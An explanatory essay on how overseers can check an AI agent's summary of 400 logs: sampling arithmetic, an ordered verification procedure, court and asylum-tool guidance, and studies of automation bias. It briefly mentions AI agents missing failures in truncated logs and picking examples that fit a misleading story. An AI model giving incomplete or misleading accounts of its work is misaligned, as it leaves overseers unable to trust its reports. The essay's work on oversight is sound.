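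Reading the two listed failures would leave the overseer's confidence at about 80 per cent, because a report that misses four failures is as likely to pass that check as one that misses none.

If an unsound report misses four failures, as in the example, an overseer would have to read about 130 random logs to catch four in five unsound reports. A random sample of 50 would miss 58 per cent of them, and finding no missed failures in that sample would raise confidence in the report only to about 87 per cent. Fifty logs can be nearly enough if the overseer knows where to look. If truncation explains four out of five unsound reports, the split described earlier, 40 of the 80 truncated logs and 10 others, would miss only about 22 per cent of unsound reports.

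The overseer can multiply the effects of several checks only if the checks fail for different reasons. An agent that never received the end of log 212 will pass three rounds of similar questions, all for the same reason, so confidence should stay close to 83 per cent rather than rise to the 87 per cent that multiplying would give.

The starting figure matters just as much. If the overseer has read the sources behind 20 earlier reports of the same kind and found 16 of the reports sound, 80 per cent is reasonable. Without such a record, 80 per cent is a guess. An overseer who starts at 50 per cent would reach only 54 per cent after the questions and 83 per cent after the check against the logs.

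The confidence an overseer needs before releasing a system depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous system would be 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the overseer needs odds of more than 50 to 1 that the system is safe, or about 98 per cent confidence. Even the check against the logs doesn't make the overseer that sure, so they would have to read more or wait.

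### An order of work

An overseer can take some of the most useful steps only before the agent starts. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, warns that AI agents analysing logs may misread data or pick examples that fit a misleading story, and that the final output doesn't show these mistakes. In Transluce's software, the agent first submits a plan for a person to approve. The plan in its demonstration selects up to 200 successful runs and gives the full text of each to a model, along with a definition of cheating. A reader of the plan can see that the agent will not examine the unsuccessful runs. For the 400 logs, a plan could show the overseer how the agent will define a serious failure and whether it will receive each log in full.

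A sensible order of work is:

1. Before the agent starts, approve its plan and tell it what the report must contain. This should include a log and line number for every claim, a list of anything it did not read in full, and the cases it found borderline. Have the operator keep the prompt, the inputs, the action log, all drafts and the exact model version.
2. Before opening the report, read a few logs picked at random.
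3. Let software compare the length of each log with the text that the agent received, and confirm that every quotation exists.
4. Ask for the rule behind "clean" and for a list of all logs with error messages, and compare both with the files.
5. Read a sample of the "clean" logs, mostly from where errors are likeliest and partly at random.
6. Give the full logs to a critic, and have it record its findings before it sees the report.
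7. Get a named person to answer for the conclusion.

If any step reveals a missed serious failure, the overseer should stop relying on the claim about the remaining logs until someone finds the cause. Only adding the failure to the list would leave other logs with the same problem unread.

Tools already exist for some of this. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe AISI software that divides a long agent run into labelled phases and lets a reviewer trace every label back to the part of the log it is based on. They tried it on an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. They also point out that analysts who use models to read logs make many choices, which threatens reproducibility. The record an overseer keeps should therefore include the settings.

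An overseer who tells the critic that the report is probably reliable may get very little criticism. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate by a factor of ten, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs.

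Few summaries need all seven steps.

| If the summary is wrong | Example | What to do before relying on it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake is cheap and easy to reverse | Notes of a routine meeting | Open the source of any claim that leads to action | The reader |
| The mistake is costly but correctable | Digest of bids for a contract | Require references and stated omissions, ask questions, read a small sample | Whoever ordered the summary |
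| The mistake is grave or hard to reverse | Report on whether an AI system is safe to release | Do all seven steps, with a sample large enough for the confidence needed | A named person with the power to stop the decision |
| The mistake harms a particular person | Asylum claim, dismissal for misconduct | Read the source in full and show the person the summary | The person who makes the decision |

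The number of decisions that rely on an AI summary tool matters, as well as the importance of each. Officials who read for themselves make different mistakes, but a shared AI summary exposes all its readers to the same errors, as *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) points out about summaries of scientific papers. A tool that thousands of people use for minor decisions may therefore deserve as much testing as one used for a single major decision.

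### What current guidance asks of readers

Under most official guidance, a human remains responsible, but the guidance differs on how much of the source that human has to read. The strictest rule applies to judges in England and Wales. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, but it requires judges to check AI output for accuracy before relying on it and says they "must always read the underlying documents". A summary can therefore help judges find evidence but can never replace reading it, however long the documents are. This rule suits people whose job is to weigh evidence, but the overseer of the 400 logs could follow it only by doing all the reading that the agent was meant to save.

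Canadian courts distinguish between using AI to summarise and using it to judge. Chief Justice Wagner told reporters that AI might summarise documents but should never analyse the facts and law to reach a judgment (Bronskill, 2026). Quebec's courts likewise allow generative AI for some supporting tasks but not for assessing evidence, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). This distinction is hard to maintain because choosing which facts to include in a summary already involves assessing them.

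Similarly, the British minister Alex Norris told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026) that the government's asylum tool is an aid and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. This makes clear who makes the decision, but not how much the decision depends on the summary.

British freedom of information law covers text that staff at public bodies generate with AI for their work, but only if the body still holds it, according to *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator. *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, a commentary in the public-sector magazine GovInsider, suggests that senior leaders should decide what to keep and how much checking is proportionate. It also recommends counting how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft, because a low count of recorded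 errors is weak evidence of accuracy if staff correct errors without recording them.

Most guidance for reports about AI systems themselves is still voluntary. The AI Security Institute announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it would work with developers on best practice but was not seeking to impose requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. A reader could ask for a higher level when more depends on the developer's claim.

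Outside access is growing slowly. In November 2026, Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's internal alignment evaluations (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

### How well reviewers catch errors

All this guidance assumes that people checking AI output will notice its mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7 per cent of the 560 assessments.

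Time pressure left that 7 per cent roughly unchanged but appeared to make the errors larger. The numbers are small, and the balance between corrections and new mistakes depends on how often the advice was wrong. Still, these experts had already reached the right answer themselves, whereas an overseer who starts with the report has no earlier judgement to defend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

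*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. An overseer who knows the subject, is accountable for the result and has enough time may therefore do better than the alarming results suggest.

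The asylum pilot could not measure how many errors officials would have caught in the worst summaries, because specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions whether or not officials had used summaries, but the officials had seen only summaries that passed this check. None of the 11 officials interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, since people often fail to notice what has influenced them, as the shoppers with the identical stockings did.

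The Home Office introduced the summary tool more widely in April 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from freedom of information replies that specialists have since checked 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22 per cent. Their form includes a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. But a poor relevance score alone cannot fail a summary, so the failure rate may understate omissions. Officials can also report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

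Decisions were often flawed before the tool arrived. The National Audit Office found significant or worse errors in 42 per cent of a sample from the year to May 2025, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. No published comparison shows whether the summaries have made decisions better or worse.

The person a summary describes may be the best reviewer available. An asylum seeker, for example, knows what they said in the interview and can spot what is missing. Illingworth points out that claimants can correct the interview record but cannot see the summary. The barristers who advised the Open Rights Group argue that fairness requires the Home Office to show claimants the summary. Affected people have caught errors in court rulings. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes and misstated outcomes, according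 to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

### Whether checking cancels the benefit

One objection to full checking is that a summary saves time only if nobody has to read the source. The asylum figures partly support this. Ministers have claimed both that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript and that officials still read every document. Illingworth replies that the pilot measured the 23 minutes as a reduction in time spent reviewing transcripts, so the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a reader who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster without skipping any of it. But the pilot can't show how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skipping.

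Lijo argues that time saved means little until someone counts the errors that got through. He imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6, leaving both errors for somebody else to discover. To compare such cases, he calculates a break-even cost,

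break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to correct (18 / 0.03). If the asylum summaries caused one extra wrong decision per hundred cases, the limit would be 2,300 minutes, or about 38 hours. Correcting a wrongful refusal could easily take lawyers and a tribunal longer than that, and this doesn't include the harm to the person refused.

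Time savings can shrink a great deal once review is included. OpenAI announced that AI models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that, according to the paper behind the test, using GPT-5 makes the work between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster once an expert has reviewed the output and redone whatever failed. Newer models fail less often, but on the same figures, even a model that never failed would make the work at most 3.6 times faster, because an expert would still have to review the output.

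The objection is much weaker against partial checks. Ignoring false alarms, a check is worth doing if

P(unsound) × P(check catches it) × cost of relying on an unsound report > cost of the check

For the 400 logs, suppose again that the report has a 20 per cent chance of being unsound. Half an hour of questions that catch a fifth of unsound reports is worthwhile if a wrong release would do damage equivalent to more than 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 12.5 hours of work. Reading 50 well-chosen logs takes 25 hours and catches about four-fifths, so it is worthwhile above roughly 156 hours. Reading the other 348 would take another 174 hours and catch only the remaining fifth, so it is worthwhile above 4,350 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The overseer can therefore get most of the protection and still skip most of the reading. But a dangerous AI system could easily do more damage than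 that, and then the overseer should read everything, or at least have several people share the work.

Making checks faster helps more than arguing over how many to do. The designers of the asylum tool left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said this was why they saved so little time. If each claim had a page number beside it, they could have confirmed it in seconds.

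An overseer may hope to stop checking once the agent has proved reliable. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the cost of missing it and R is the cost of repairing it. With values of 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the limit is about 0.85 per cent. But it takes 352 checks in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below that. An overseer who reads 50 logs from each report would need eight reports without a single missed failure, all from the same model, which the developer may well replace first.
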